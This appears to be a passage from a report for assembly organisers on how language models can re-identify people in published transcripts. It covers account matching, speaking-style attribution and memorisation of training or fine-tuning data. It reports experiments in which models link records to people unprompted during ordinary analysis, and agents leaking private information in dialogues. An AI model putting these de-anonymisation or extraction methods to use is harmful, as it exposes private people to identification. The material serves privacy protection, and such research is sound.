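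These results also mean that some of the apparent skill in the account-matching experiments could be recognition of accounts from training. Lermen and colleagues accept that their models had probably been trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts, but argue that memory alone can't explain the results, because more reasoning improved them. Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning can also improve a model's recall. At the highest effort, Fable 5.2's success with slightly familiar accounts rose from 8% to 38%.

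### When the attacker has a list of names

Desai and colleagues also gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and its success on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have named. This should worry organisers who publish lists of members, but the model had already been trained on many of these reviewers' work. A list of residents who don't appear in its training data would help much less, unless the attacker could also search for them.

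Even a very short list of candidates may not help when they are too alike. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors. The better model picked the right author 42% of the time, and human researchers 11%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the human figure is suspicious, and it is better to compare the model with chance than with people.

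Accuracy depended on how much the candidates' research overlapped. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and contained the true author 84% of the time. When the candidates' research overlapped most closely, the shortlist averaged 2.8 names and contained the author about 51% of the time, slightly less than the 56% expected from choosing that many of the five names at random. Members of an assembly all discuss the same subject, so their opinions alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

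### Names that emerge from harmless-looking tasks

A model can also link a record to a person when nobody has asked it to, which matters to organisers who use models only to sort and summarise. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small invented tables, one with identities and one without. Each table had ten rows, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one condition, the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In the others, the user asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables, or to find a particular person. The figures show how often each model picked out the right person, over 60 pairs of tables:

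| Model | Ordinary question | Request to find a match | Request to find a particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 98% |

The large gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 on the ordinary question suggests that the analysis does not require this behaviour. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate from 77% to 7%, while its task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. But when the user asked about a particular person, the same instruction cut completion from 99% to 45%.

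Simple summarising carries less risk than this experiment suggests. The researchers chose questions that a model could answer only by using both tables, so it had to compare the records. A model that summarises one assembly transcript, with no web access and no other files, can compare it only with what it learned in training. The risk would grow if an organiser let the model search the web or gave it the registration forms with the transcript.

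Ordinary conversations were much harder to link than these tables. The same team masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations with ChatGPT and gave them all to a search agent. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the match because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 users. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people.

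### People who have not made themselves public

The closest evidence on ordinary users comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match people's later conversations to their earlier ones, using embeddings without a reasoning stage. They set the attack so that it wrongly claimed to recognise 10% of the people it had never seen. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers using coding assistants, and for at most about 10% of several hundred or more general users.

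If the pool contained as many strangers as known users, at least half of the matches in the attack on the general users would be false. Their conversations were short (a median of 45 words), and the researchers told users apart by internet address and browser, so someone who changed devices counted as two people. Longer transcripts or a reasoning stage might raise the rate of correct matches. Even so, the contrast with the programmers suggests that people who keep returning to a distinctive project are much easier to link than people who ask about everyday matters.

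An assembly member could resemble either group. Someone who spends three days describing the same family's search for housing gives an attacker a distinctive story to trace, while someone who mostly reacts to other people's proposals does not. AgentDoxx can't show how easily a search agent would trace the housing story, because its interviews are about work, and people post about their work online far more readily than about their evictions or illnesses. None of these experiments includes an attacker who already knows the speaker.

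## Experiments on speaking style in transcribed conversation

Stylometry can measure an assembly member's habits of speech even if the member never mentions a traceable detail. Researchers have tested this mainly on telephone calls and podcasts. In most of the tests, a program estimates how likely it is that two transcripts come from the same speaker.

### Turning speech into numbers

Writers leave clues to their identity in their punctuation, capital letters and spelling, but in a transcript these come from the transcriber. Speech has other clues, such as fillers ("um"), acknowledgements ("uh-huh"), phrases that steer a conversation ("well", "I mean"), false starts and the length of each turn.

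The simplest methods count features of the text, such as overlapping sequences of four characters. For example, "you know" contains "you ", "ou k", "u kn", " kno" and "know". These counts capture favourite words, word endings and short phrases without anyone having to choose beforehand which ones matter. Sequences that appear in few transcripts usually get more weight.

The program then compares the two lists of counts, often by their cosine similarity. For lists *a* and *b*:

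cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The result is 1 if both speakers use all the entries in the same proportions and 0 if they have no entries in common. In an invented example, one transcript contains "um", "like" and "you know" 20, 5 and 2 times per thousand words. A second transcript, with rates of 18, 6 and 3, has a similarity to the first of 0.995. A third, with rates of 3, 15 and 10, has a similarity to the first of 0.41. Real methods compare thousands of entries, and real speakers rarely differ this clearly.

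Newer methods learn what to compare by training a neural network on many texts by known authors. The network learns to give texts by the same author similar strings of numbers, called style vectors. One widely used network, LUAR, was trained on Reddit comments by a million people. Another, CISR, was trained in a way meant to make it ignore topic and respond only to style. Style vectors can be powerful, but it is hard to find out which habits they record.

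### Telephone calls with the topic under control

Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023), in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, built the test that much of the later work uses. They used the Fisher corpus of 11,699 telephone calls between people who generally didn't know each other. Each pair talked for up to ten minutes about an assigned topic, and people transcribed the calls by hand. Many speakers took part in several calls, so the researchers knew which transcripts shared a speaker. One person's side of a call contains about 1,400 words in 100 utterances.

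The researchers deleted everyone's first five utterances because callers introduced themselves there, and the names made matching much easier. Names would also make matching easier in civic transcripts. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a language model extracted speakers' names from transcripts of council meetings, which almost always require members of the public to introduce themselves. When both the model and a human reader found a name, the surnames matched 74% of the time.

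Topic is harder to remove than names. If one caller talks about cameras in every conversation, a program can match the transcripts without learning anything about that caller's style. Aggazzotti and colleagues therefore made three sets of pairs:

- **No control.** The same-speaker pairs come from different calls, and so do the different-speaker pairs, whatever the topics.
- **Same topic.** The same-speaker pairs come from calls on different topics. The different-speaker pairs come from calls on the same topic.
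- **Same call.** The same-speaker pairs are as in the second set, but each different-speaker pair consists of the two sides of a single conversation.

They first tried existing methods without any training on telephone calls. These are the AUCs on transcripts with no capital letters and little punctuation:

| Method | No control | Same topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character sequences | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
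| LUAR (learned style) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Weighted word overlap | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| CISR (style with less topic) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SBERT (meaning) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The two best methods fall almost to chance when the different-speaker pairs come from the same call, so much of their earlier success must have come from what people talked about. SBERT, which compares meaning, does far worse than chance because it scores the two sides of one conversation as more similar than one person's speech in two conversations.

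CISR seems to be the exception, but its result depends on marks the transcribers added. They put brackets around laughter and other noises, and double parentheses around words they weren't sure of. When the researchers removed these marks, CISR's AUC in the same-call test fell from 0.65 to 0.49. The marks do contain information about the speaker, since someone who laughs a lot or mumbles will have more of them. An organiser can delete them without harming most analyses.

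### Why training produced scores above 0.9

The researchers then trained a small classifier for each method on about 3,300 pairs of transcripts of other people. In the same-call test, SBERT's AUC rose from 0.28 to 0.94 and LUAR's from 0.55 to 0.89.

Such a large gain is suspicious for a method that compares meaning, and it probably comes from how the researchers built the pairs. Two transcripts by the same speaker are always on different topics and share 11% of their nouns on average, while two by different speakers come from the same conversation and share 20%. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a large overlap as a sign of different speakers, a rule that would be useless almost anywhere else. The SBERT classifier trained on same-call pairs had an AUC of 0.53 when the researchers tested it on pairs with no topic control.

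The results with no topic control in either training or testing are more credible, because this shortcut isn't available there. LUAR reached 0.84, and a version whose style vectors were also trained on Fisher transcripts reached 0.91. Speakers' favourite subjects may still have contributed to both figures. That matters to a linguist who wants to isolate style, but an attacker can use a speaker's hobbies as well as their filler words.

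### Looking inside a stylometric model

Learned vectors make it hard to separate style from subject matter. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, built a more transparent model, StyloSpeaker, and tested it on the same pairs of calls. It counts sequences of characters, words and parts of speech, as well as contractions and 390 function words such as "the" and "of". It also measures sentence length and vocabulary variety, among many other features.

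For each feature, StyloSpeaker takes the absolute difference *d*ᵢ between the two transcripts. It then combines the differences by logistic regression:

P(same speaker) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ))

Training sets the constant *b* and the weights *w*ᵢ. A negative weight means that a large difference in that feature is evidence of two different people. Anyone can read the weights to see which features the model relies on.

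StyloSpeaker scored an AUC of 0.86 with no topic control, 0.83 with the same topic, and 0.86 or 0.89 in the same-call test, depending on the style of transcript. Speakers are unlikely to be easier to tell apart by style when they are in the same conversation, and the feature weights explain the higher score. With no topic control, the most informative features included "um", "er", "like", "mhm", "you know" and laughter. In the other two tests, words such as "family", "friends" and "computer" became important, and large differences in their use counted as evidence for the *same* speaker. StyloSpeaker therefore relied on much the same shortcut as SBERT, so the 0.86 with no topic control is a better guide to what style can do than the 0.89.

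In that test, the features that indicated different speakers also had larger weights than those that indicated the same speaker. This makes sense because someone who says "um" in every sentence is probably not the person who never says it, but many people say it at a moderate rate, so style is more useful for ruling people out than for identifying one person.

### From a pair of transcripts to a list of members

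If an AUC of 0.83 held for every speaker in an assembly of 100, an attacker with a speech sample from each member would, on average, rank about 17 of the 99 wrong members above the right one.

If the scores for right and wrong matches follow bell curves of equal width, the right member ranks first about one time in seven and in the top 18 about two times in three. An attacker who always chose the top name would therefore usually be wrong. Shortening a list from 100 names to 18 corresponds to about 2.5 bits of information, compared with 9 for the paramedic's job in the earlier example. Style alone would usually shorten the list without identifying the speaker, but one remark about a job might then be enough to identify them.

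*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) shows the same problem with a much longer list. It tested 47 neural models on written texts in ten languages. The best model at judging whether two texts had the same author reached an AUC of 0.968. But when models had to search 21,808 texts for another by the same author, the best at this task put one in the top five only 25.8% of the time. In a list that long, an AUC of 0.968 would on average leave about 700 wrong texts ranked above a right one. The AUC is probably inflated too, because the different-author pairs appear to include texts in different languages, which are trivial to tell apart.

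A match on style is also hard to interpret. An attacker can look up how many paramedics work in a town, but Aggazzotti and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that there are no population figures for how rare a way of speaking is. They warned against using such models where it matters how a decision was reached, and said the models would not meet the US courts' standard for scientific evidence, though a gossip or an angry employer would not apply that standard.

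### Language models and speakers who stand out

The Fisher experiments used fairly small, specialised models. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models on podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 English speakers. A model read about 200 words from an unknown speaker and 20 utterances from a known one, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the two speakers were to be the same person.

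When the two samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with about 0.70 for SBERT. The models had no training on the task and very little text to work with. The researchers could not rule out that the models used personal facts or leftover similarities in topic, so these results cannot be treated as measures of style alone.

The two language models had nearly identical AUCs on one of the podcast collections, 0.790 and 0.789, but they would pose very different threats. GPT-5-mini was much better at recognising a minority of same-speaker pairs with very few mistakes. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1% of different-speaker pairs, GPT-5-mini accepted 27.7% of same-speaker pairs and Llama accepted 13.3%. With false acceptances at 0.1%, the figures were 12.1% and 1.1%.

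These rates give an estimate of what share of accepted names would be correct for lists of the lengths discussed earlier. If a list contains the right person and *n* others, that share is roughly 0.277 / (0.277 + 0.01*n*) at the first threshold and 0.121 / (0.121 + 0.001*n*) at the stricter one.

| People on the list | Correct names at 1% false acceptances | Correct names at 0.1% false acceptances |
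|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 55% |
| 29 | 50% | 81% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% |

Someone who knows which five people sat in a small group, and has a sample of each one's speech, could use style alone to name about a quarter of the speakers fairly reliably. For the rest, the model would accept no match or, occasionally, a wrong one. The figures in the right-hand column are less certain because the 0.1% threshold depends on few false matches. All of the figures assume that assembly members are as distinctive as podcasters.

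The same models could also predict with some accuracy whether two speakers had the same accent (North American or other) or the same sex. Across episodes, GPT-5-mini's AUC was 0.77 for accent and 0.67 for sex. The models could not reliably predict whether two speakers were in the same age group. The labels came mostly from software that analysed the speakers' voices, so they are imperfect. Still, the accent result means that a transcript may reveal something about a speaker's origins even after the organiser has deleted every mention of those origins.

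Better attacks are likely. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used a single prompt and asked for one answer per pair. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues found that calculating a match from the probabilities a model assigns to a text works substantially better than prompting a model of similar size for an answer. They studied authorship in general, so the method may not work as well on speech.

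### Errors in automatic transcripts

Human transcribers prepared the original Fisher transcripts, but organisers now mostly use software, whose mistakes might hide people's speaking habits. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the same-topic test using transcripts of the calls from five speech recognition systems, with word error rates from 14% to 32%.

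Transcription errors made little difference. LUAR's AUC was 0.71 on the human transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.74 on the automatic ones, and it was slightly higher for four of the five automatic systems than for the human transcripts. More of the errors fell on small words and fillers than on content words, and many were harmless changes such as "yes" for "yeah". The researchers suggest that other errors may even help an attacker. If someone pronounces a word unusually, a human writes the intended word, but software may write something closer to the sound, and may do so every time that person says it.

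To test how inaccurate a transcript must be before matching fails, the researchers transcribed the English calls with a German system. It got 90% of the words wrong, but matching didn't get significantly worse. They then replaced every word in every transcript with the same word, which left only the length of each utterance. The models still did better than chance, and fell to chance only when the researchers cut all utterances to ten words. This may be a quirk of the data, because in another version of the transcripts, which starts a new utterance at every interruption, the AUC from length alone fell from about 0.67 to about 0.57.

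The experiment gave the attacker two advantages. The software always had the correct speaker labels, taken from either the human transcribers' timings or a separate recording channel. Nobody has measured how much diarisation errors at an assembly would hinder re-identification. Models trained on clean human transcripts also did poorly on automatic ones, so an attacker would need training transcripts of the same type as those being attacked.

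### Length of transcript and disguised voices

Speaking habits are easier to measure with more text. In the 2023 Fisher experiments, all the methods improved as the researchers raised the number of utterances per speaker from 25 to 75, and then began to level off. A student at the MIT assembly, with about 220 turns, would be well past that point.

Short excerpts give some protection. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues cut the unknown speaker's text from 200 words to 50, GPT-5-mini's equal error rate rose from 28.5% to 35.0%. Cutting the known speaker's sample from 20 utterances to five had less effect. An organiser has some control over how much text is available from each unknown speaker, but only if the published excerpts carry no common label, because ten 50-word excerpts marked "participant 14" add up to 500 words.

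Some organisers may prefer to release recordings with the voices disguised. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, tested this on Fisher calls. Software gave every utterance a new voice, and the attacker tried to match speakers from the disguised sound, from an automatic transcript of it, or from both. The attacker had trained only on ordinary speech. These are the equal error rates when both samples were in disguise:

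| Evidence | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone (baseline) | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Words alone | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Sound and words | 37.2% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The attack on the words outperformed the attack on the sound and improved more with each extra utterance, as one would expect if the disguise changes the voice but not the vocabulary. However, the sound-only baseline was weak. A better way of pooling the sound gave an error rate of 22.8% with 15 utterances, or 7.0% if the attacker could also train on disguised speech. Without any disguise, the error rate was between 2% and 4%. A transcript is therefore much safer than a recording, even a disguised one. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that an attack on the words alone improved with more utterances, though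 paraphrasing the transcript reduced its performance to around chance.

Forensic scientists combine evidence from a speaker's words and voice to compare speakers. *Fusing linguistic and acoustic information for automated forensic speaker comparison* (2024) reports that adding a speaker's most frequent words to voice analysis can help, especially for intercepted calls with background noise.

### Languages other than English

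Most of this evidence is in English, but the approach has also worked in Dutch. Scheijen (2020), in *Forensic speaker recognition*, compared conversations by 250 people from a similar background, using only common words unrelated to the topic. The method was right in 94% of its decisions at the best of the settings Scheijen tried. Accuracy also depended on the length of the sample, so 94% is an optimistic estimate for a typical transcript. Still, this is some of the better evidence that style itself can identify people, since a program given only words such as "the" and "but" can't use someone's hobbies.

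The AuthBench results for written text vary by language. The best search model put a text by the right author in its top five results 42% of the time in Chinese, 23% in English and 19% in Russian. The sources of the texts also differ by language, so this does not show that Chinese writers are more distinctive. In Arabic, a simple count of character sequences did slightly better than any of the main neural models. Organisers in countries where language models perform poorly may therefore still face a re-identification risk from older methods.

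### What a shared discussion changes

At an assembly, everyone discusses the same subject in every session. None of the three Fisher tests matches this, because the two that control for topic always compare samples from the same speaker on different topics. Tsaprazlis and colleagues came closer by taking both samples in each pair from the same podcast episode, whether or not the speaker was the same. The specialised neural models did little better than chance, with equal error rates of 45% to 49%, but the two stronger language models still had an AUC of 0.72.

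An organiser might give members new numbers at each session, so that details from different days no longer share a label. An attacker could then try to link the sessions by speaking style. With an AUC of 0.72 and 29 members, about eight of the 28 others would on average rank above the right one, so most of the links would be wrong. The attack might do better with the much longer transcripts of a real session. It might also do worse, because assembly members mostly have the same role, whereas a podcast host asks questions and a guest answers them, which makes them easy to tell apart.

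People in conversation also tend to adopt each other's ways of speaking. Aggazzotti and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this convergence could be one reason two people on the same call were so hard to tell apart. In a small side experiment with about 100 pairs per test, CISR's AUC with no topic control was 0.75 on the first 50 utterances of a call and 0.65 on the last 50, which fits the idea. But the other methods mostly did better on the last 50, and nobody has separated convergence from shared topic. If convergence happens within ten minutes between strangers, it could go further over several days in a small group. Members would then sound more like each other and perhaps less like they do at home.

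A person's speaking style remains recognizable across some changes of setting. *Likelihood ratio based authorship verification methods applied to forensic voice comparison tasks* (2024) reports tests of three standard authorship methods on transcripts of 97 people from West Yorkshire, each of whom did four speaking tasks. The methods gave useful evidence about identity in most of the experiments. This suggests that a member's contributions to a plenary could help identify the same person in a small group.

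In *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025) identified speakers from text alone about 70% of the time in conversations among more than two people. The speakers were characters in two television comedies. Scriptwriters try to give each character a distinctive voice, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately residents discussing housing could be identified.

An attacker's greatest obstacle is getting a comparison sample. Search agents can look for a fact anywhere on the web, but matching a person's style requires enough text already under their name. For many residents, the only such text is written posts, which are a poor substitute for speech. Aggazzotti and Smith report that all the systems performed poorly in a 2023 competition to match authors across essays, emails, interviews and speech transcripts.

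Recorded speech at public meetings would suit an attacker better. Residents who volunteer for an assembly may also tend to speak at council meetings, where they give their names and discuss local policy in their own words. Software can now collect and label these speeches for whole regions. Assembly members who were already active in local politics are therefore probably the most exposed to a style match, while those who have never spoken in public before face little risk from it.

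## Experiments on what models retain from text

All the attacks described so far start with a transcript that the attacker can read. A model that has processed a transcript might also reveal parts of it to people who have never seen it. How likely this is depends on how the model received the text, and people who talk about AI "training on your data" often don't distinguish between four different cases.

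Developers train a general model on trillions of words, mostly from the web. They or their customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. Both processes change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A prompt, the text a user supplies with a request, does not change the weights. Logs are copies of prompts and answers that the company running the model keeps on its servers.

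| Where a participant's words go | Could they reappear? | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of a general model | Rarely word for word, unless the data contain many copies | Anyone who uses the model |
| Fine-tuning data | More easily, especially if the collection is small | Anyone who can use the fine-tuned model |
| Prompt | Yes, word for word, in the answer to that prompt | Anyone who reads the answer |
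| Provider's logs | Yes, because the provider has a stored copy | The provider's staff, courts and thieves, and other users if the provider trains on its logs |

### How researchers measure memorisation

Extraction means prompting a model to reproduce text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The model is given the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and the test checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

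A model's output varies, so researchers often prompt it several times. If the model produces the right text with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, 32 attempts give a 28% chance. Researchers can recognize a success because they already know the right answer, but an attacker who received 32 different telephone numbers would not know which, if any, was real.

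A model can also guess correctly without having memorised anything, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calls for a comparison with similar text that the model never saw. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records and tested whether the models could complete personal names from them. Google's Gemma 3 12B completed 40 names correctly after fine-tuning, but it had completed 51 before it was trained on any of the records, so the 40 correct names don't by themselves show that it had memorised the records.

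Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting sequences in the training data. They write or select some text, insert part of it a known number of times, and leave the rest out for comparison.

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version calculates the model's loss on a text of *T* tokens:

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

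A low loss means the model could easily predict each token from the ones before it, as tends to happen with training text. The attacker must already have the text, so this test cannot reveal what an unknown participant said. It could confirm that a leaked paragraph came from a particular assembly's data.

Membership tests usually do poorly on general models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used one of the strongest attacks and got an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. But a few documents can be badly exposed even when the average result is poor. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, each containing an email address or telephone number. For 83 of them (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number when given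 the text before it, but not when given unrelated text. The rate was 12.1% for ordinary prose and 35.8% for computer code and similar material. Maricato did not control for how often each address or number appeared in the training data, so some may have leaked because they were repeated on many web pages.

### Copies and corpus size

The best controlled evidence on repetition comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with planted passages, including biographies and chats. They randomly assigned each planted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights, and the corpora contained 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

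These are the AUCs of the simple loss test for the larger model and corpus:

| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this test, memorisation was almost undetectable after a single copy and unmistakable after 64. It was stronger when the same planted text went into the smaller corpus, so a text's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus matters. If only that ratio mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would be equivalent to 480 copies in the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. Commercial models would probably need fewer copies, because they are usually much larger than Hubble's, and the team found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies.

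Retention also depended on when the planted text appeared in training. If it appeared only in the first quarter, the final model no longer retained it, but if it appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than if the copies had been spread throughout. An organiser who publishes a transcript can't control when in training it appears.

The planted chats are the closest of these tests to a transcript with speaker labels. The researchers gave the speakers random usernames and later asked the models to match a description of a speaker to one of ten usernames. The best result was 34%, for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked to match a username to a description instead, the models did little better than chance. The models had memorised the chats but mostly could not use them to work out what a given speaker was like.

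Studies of other models also suggest that text repeated in the training data is much easier to extract. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. For one model, extraction succeeded with 0.9% of passages that appeared once in the data, 1.1% of those that appeared two to nine times, and 48.5% of those that appeared ten or more times, although the last group had only 26 passages.

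Their results also suggest that ordinary users rarely come across long passages of training text by accident. When the researchers prompted the models with everyday sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when they used the beginnings of training documents. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as under attack, but most of it was standard material such as software licences.

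Commercial models can retain very long texts. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two books still in copyright. For the first Harry Potter book, each model's best attempt recovered between 4% and 96% of the text. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The team had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised, and famous books are quoted and copied far more than any assembly transcript.

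### A transcript on one website or on many

If a transcript appears on only one website, a general model is therefore unlikely to reproduce it word for word. The Hubble result for single copies doesn't rule out such reproduction, though, because Wei and colleagues describe their tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorised. A member who tells the same story on all three days of an assembly also gives the model several versions of it, even if the organiser publishes the transcript only once.

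The risk rises if news sites, archives and campaign groups copy the transcript. Developers usually delete duplicate documents before training, but a story that ten journalists each tell in their own words will survive this filter. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the same biographies and could still recover the personal details. With many copies, the larger of these models was better at recovering details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

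While a transcript is online, anyone can read it without extracting it from a model. Memorisation matters more after the organiser takes the transcript down, because deleting the web page does not change models that developers have already trained. Removing text from a trained model is difficult. Wei and colleagues tested three methods of removing half of the most-repeated biographies from a model, and each also damaged what the model retained of the biographies it was supposed to keep.

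### Fine-tuning on one assembly

An organiser might fine-tune a small model on an assembly's transcripts, perhaps to sort later discussions or to let the public question a simulated assembly. The MIT assembly produced only 6,300 turns, so each turn would influence the small model far more than a single web page influences a general model.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (*TRAP*, 2026) fine-tuned models on student essays that contained real names, addresses and telephone numbers, and on clinical and synthetic records. Models memorised more of each record when the collection was smaller. They also memorised more as training continued, until it had run about ten times as long as it took for their predictions on new text to stop improving. Ending training as soon as those predictions stopped improving prevented much of the memorisation, but it protected rare details least, because the common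 material determines when to stop.

The researchers then tested an extreme case of this problem. Into a collection of 2,000 records, they put 20 containing random numbers, which a model could learn only by rote. The model memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly, while its overall performance still looked good. In an assembly, the equivalent might be one member's description of an unusual illness.

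Fine-tuned models also tend to reproduce a detail more often when the training data contains more copies of it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and telephone numbers in a fine-tuning collection of more than 75,000 examples. When prompted with the preceding text, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the details planted ten times, and Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88%. Two other models reproduced only 8% and 6% after 20 copies, but 62% and 46% after 50. In a further test, which used the same 50 details for every number of copies, Gemma 2 reproduced none after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Every model went through the data three times, so ten copies meant 30 exposures.

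These rates are probably higher than they would be for an assembly, because one of the training tasks was to find and repeat personal details. Szep and colleagues instead used hospital records that contained names but trained the models to write only the follow-up plan, so the models never had to produce a name in training. The smallest Llama model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one after. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

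The two experiments suggest that what a model is fine-tuned to do affects the risk. As in the hospital case, a model trained to label members' turns by theme doesn't have to predict the text of those turns, whereas one trained to talk like the members has to predict every word they said, as with the student essays. Organisers have much more reason to worry about releasing the second kind.

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with less compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that it led to far less memorisation than full fine-tuning. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, so it evidently isn't enough to prevent memorisation when details recur. Removing identifiers before training also reduces leakage but, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), does not necessarily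 eliminate it. A model trained on a transcript without names could still reproduce a member's story, which a search agent could then use to look for the person.

Stronger measures change the training. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, training with differential privacy prevented all attempted extractions, but made the models much worse at their tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead trained a second model on separate records and penalised the first whenever it predicted a token much better than the second did. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. But the method has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

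### Prompts and imitations of interviewees

A model can quote any part of a transcript in its prompt exactly, without having memorised it. A public chatbot that receives an assembly's raw transcript with every question could therefore show it to anyone who asks. Instructing the model to be discreet is a weak defence. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 dialogues between pairs of AI agents and found that more capable models leaked more private information. Leakage rose by up to three times as the dialogues grew from one turn to six.

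Market researchers and social scientists now prompt language models to imitate individual people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for two hours each. To make each person's "digital twin", the researchers put the interview of about 6,500 words into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer new questions as that person would. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) used the same approach with a Google model and repeated some of the tests with an OpenAI model, so both companies' systems processed the participants' material.

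Whoever controls such a twin holds the transcript, and anyone who can question the twin may be able to extract parts of it. Every twin is also an incomplete copy, as *Synthetic Personalities* acknowledges, so it will sometimes express opinions the real person doesn't hold. A neighbour who recognised an assembly member from their twin could blame the member for something the model made up.

Other projects fine-tune a single model on data from many people. Centaur, for example, used 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. Each participant has little influence on such a model, whereas a model fine-tuned to imitate the 29 members of an assembly would depend heavily on each member's data.

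### What providers keep

Providers may keep prompts long after the model has answered. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compared the main companies' terms as they stood in autumn 2025. (Li is Tianshi Li, who also worked on the attacks on Anthropic's interviews.)

- **Anthropic** had just begun to train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. It kept the conversations for five years, or for 30 days if the user opted out.
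- **OpenAI** trained on conversations from free and Plus accounts unless the user opted out.
- **Google** kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. It kept those that its reviewers had read for three years, even if the user deleted them.

Business customers generally had better terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on their data by default. Anthropic could exceed its ordinary storage limits, keeping a conversation for up to two years if its safety software flagged it and up to ten if the user rated an answer. Providers can change such terms at short notice, as Anthropic did that September, so an organiser needs to check the current contract. A volunteer facilitator who pastes a transcript into a personal account for a summary may expose it to training and years of storage, even if the organiser's own account carries neither risk.

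Stored text can also leak without involving a model. In January 2025 security researchers found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats.

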